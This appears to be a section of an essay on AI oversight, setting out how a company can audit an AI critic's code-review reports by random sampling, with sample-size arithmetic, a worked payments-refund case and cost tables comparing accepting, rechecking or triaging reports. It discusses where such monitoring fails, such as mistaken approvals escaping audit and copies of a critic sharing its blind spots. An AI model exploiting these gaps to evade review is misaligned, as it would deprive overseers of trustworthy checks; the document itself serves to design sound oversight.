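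### Auditing a random sample

The track record in the table must not come from the overseer's own decisions. The company can get it by choosing critiques at random and having an auditor investigate each one from scratch. Software should choose the critiques, because an overseer would tend to pick those it already doubted. The auditor should receive a neutral question, such as "Can a customer get a refund without approval?", and see the critic's answer only after answering it.

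The number of audits depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If the critic's true error rate is *p* and the company wants to be within a margin *m* of it with 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

For an error rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 3.8416 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004, or about 456 audits. About 95% of random samples of this size would give an estimate between 3% and 7%. A margin of one point would take about 1,825 audits, and a margin of five points would take 73. If the company has only 1,000 critiques, about 314 audits are enough for the two-point margin, because the sample is a large share of them.

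A company that only wants to know whether the rate is below 5% can sometimes stop much sooner. If the true rate were 5% or more, the chance of finding no mistakes in 59 random audits would be less than 5%. But if the company found even one mistake, it would need a larger sample.

Flaw reports and approvals need separate samples because a critic can be reliable on one and not the other. This doubles the number of audits to 912 for the two-point margin. The company also has to audit new samples when it replaces the critic or starts giving it a very different kind of program.

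Auditors make mistakes too, and a bigger sample does not remove them. Suppose 5% of the critic's findings are wrong, and an auditor recognises 80% of the wrong findings but also calls 3% of the correct ones wrong. The measured error rate will be 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 6.9%.

### The payments case with an accurate critic

In its original form, the critic's report on the payments program would not satisfy the rule. "The refund function never checks the user's role" combines a fact that the overseer can see with one that it cannot. The critic has to split them:

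1. The refund function contains no role check.
2. Nothing that runs before the function checks the role either.
3. The specification requires a check.
4. The flaw is serious enough to block the release.

Software confirms that the quoted code matches the program. The overseer then reads the forty lines and accepts the first claim. The critic has cited nothing for the second claim, so the overseer sends it back and asks which routes lead to the refund function and which files the critic searched on each. The critic replies that there are three routes: the customer website, a tool for support staff, and an overnight job that refunds cancelled orders. It lists eleven files and reports no role check in any of them.

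The overseer then reads the sentence "only authorised staff may issue refunds", along with the specification's definitions. It decides that authorisation depends on a person's role, so restricting the refund page to computers in the support office is not enough. It applies this reading to the current release and asks the human whether it should govern later ones. The company's release rule blocks any release with a flaw that lets a customer take money without approval, so the fourth claim depends mainly on the second.

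The possible loss is well above $10,000, which triggers fresh review of the second claim. An engineer logs in to a test copy of the program as a customer, requests a refund and receives it. The overseer blocks the release. It also notices that the critic gave the wrong line number for the start of the refund function. The error does not affect the decision, so the overseer records it and does not send the critique back.

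Accepting the critique immediately would have led to the same decision without the extra exchange or the engineer's hour of work. But because of that extra work, the human learns that a customer obtained a refund in a test, not just that the overseer agreed with the critic.

### The same case with an overlooked role check

Now suppose the program does check the user's role, in a gateway that examines every user request before passing it on. A settings file configures the gateway to reject refund requests from anyone outside the support staff. The critic worked backwards from the refund function through the code that calls it, so it missed the rule in the settings file.

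The overseer sees the same forty lines and the same list of eleven files. Nothing in the critique shows that it is wrong. An overseer that knew the program well might ask why the list left out the settings file, but one that had never seen the rest of the program probably would not.

The worker model may object and cite the line in the settings file. The overseer opens the file and finds that the line conflicts with the critic's second claim. If it then dismissed the whole report, it would repeat the Fifth Circuit's mistake in the Pullman case. The line shows only that the gateway refuses some requests, so there may still be a route to the refund function that doesn't pass through the gateway.

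Even if the worker does not object, the size of the possible loss triggers fresh review. The engineer requests a refund through the website as a customer, and the program refuses. The engineer then checks the other routes. The support tool also sends its requests through the gateway and rejects a customer's login. The overnight job takes no requests from users and refunds only orders that the company has already cancelled. After a day's work, the engineer concludes that a customer cannot get an unauthorised refund. The overseer rejects the report, and the release goes ahead a day late.

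The rule works here because refunds involve a lot of money. Suppose the critic made the same mistake about a function that lets staff change the wording on receipts. Without an objection, nothing would trigger fresh review, and the overseer would accept the false report. Engineers would then add an unnecessary second role check. A random audit might catch the mistake, but most critiques would never be audited.

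A test can also mislead. If the gateway's settings are correct in the test copy but wrong in the live program, the engineer will see the test copy refuse the refund even though customers can get one from the live program. The overseer would then reject a true report with more confidence than before the test. The engineer should compare the two sets of settings before relying on the result.

The rule offers even less protection when a critic wrongly approves a program, because only the audits of approvals can reveal the mistake. If the company audits 456 of every 10,000 approvals, a mistaken approval has about a 95% chance of escaping an audit. The company could still learn from the audits how common such mistakes are and decide whether to replace the critic.

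### Accepting everything or rechecking everything

A company could avoid most of this procedure by always accepting the critic's reports or always rechecking them. An invented example shows when the rule is worth the extra work. Suppose a critic reports 1,000 flaws, and 100 of those reports are false. Accepting a false report costs $5,000 in delay and wasted work, while rejecting a true one costs $20,000. A full recheck costs $1,000, catches 95% of false reports, and wrongly rejects 1% of true ones.

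Under the rule, the overseer spends $50 on each report and sends 150 of them for a full recheck, including 60 of the false ones:

| | Always accept | Proposed rule | Always recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewing | $0 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| False reports accepted | 100 | 43 | 5 |
| True reports rejected | 0 | About 1 | 9 |
| Cost of mistakes | $500,000 | $233,000 | $205,000 |
| Total cost | $500,000 | $433,000 | $1,205,000 |

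The rule costs the least in this example, but only modestly less than accepting every report. If a false report cost less than about $3,800, accepting every report would be cheaper. Of the reports that the triggers send for a recheck, 40% are false, compared with 10% of all reports. If the triggers did no better than chance, the rule would cost more than accepting everything.

These totals leave out the cost of the audits. At $1,000 each, 456 audits would cost $456,000, far more than the $67,000 that the rule saves on 1,000 reports. Spread over 10,000 reports, the audits would cost about $46 per report, less than the $67 per report that the rule saves. A company with few critiques should therefore accept a wider margin of error or share audit results with other companies that use the same critic on similar programs.

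Plain acceptance is sensible for a reliable critic whose mistakes do little harm. But it gives the company no way to notice if the critic gets worse, so a company that accepts every report should still pay for some audits.

### If rechecking costs almost nothing

One objection is that the rule imitates institutions where review is expensive, but an AI model might recheck a report for a few cents.

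The objection is right about cost. With the figures above, rechecking every report is cheaper than the proposed rule if each recheck costs less than about $92. If a company can buy rechecks this accurate for a few cents, it should recheck every report.

Courts had other reasons for deference, but these are weaker for AI. In 1985, the committee behind the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure supported deference even to findings based only on documents. This was partly because more fact-finding on appeal would undermine trial courts' legitimacy with litigants and encourage appeals. An AI critic has no public legitimacy to protect, and a company can limit the number of objections.

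A cheap recheck may not be accurate, however. Suppose the second model is a copy of the critic, so it catches only 20 of the 100 false reports and still rejects nine true ones. The mistakes would cost $580,000, which is more than the company would lose by accepting every report, even if the rechecks were free. Running more copies could lead to more true reports being rejected. If any one of ten rechecks could overturn a report, and each independently rejected 1% of the true ones, the company would lose about 86 of its 900 true reports. Requiring a majority to agree would prevent most of those losses, but it would not catch false reports that every copy accepts.

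Even an accurate recheck creates work. In the example, it would disagree with the critic about 104 of the 1,000 reports, 95 of them false and nine true. If the company always sides with the recheck, it is deferring to the second model instead of the first, and has to audit that model as well. If people settle the disagreements at half an hour each, they will need 52 hours.
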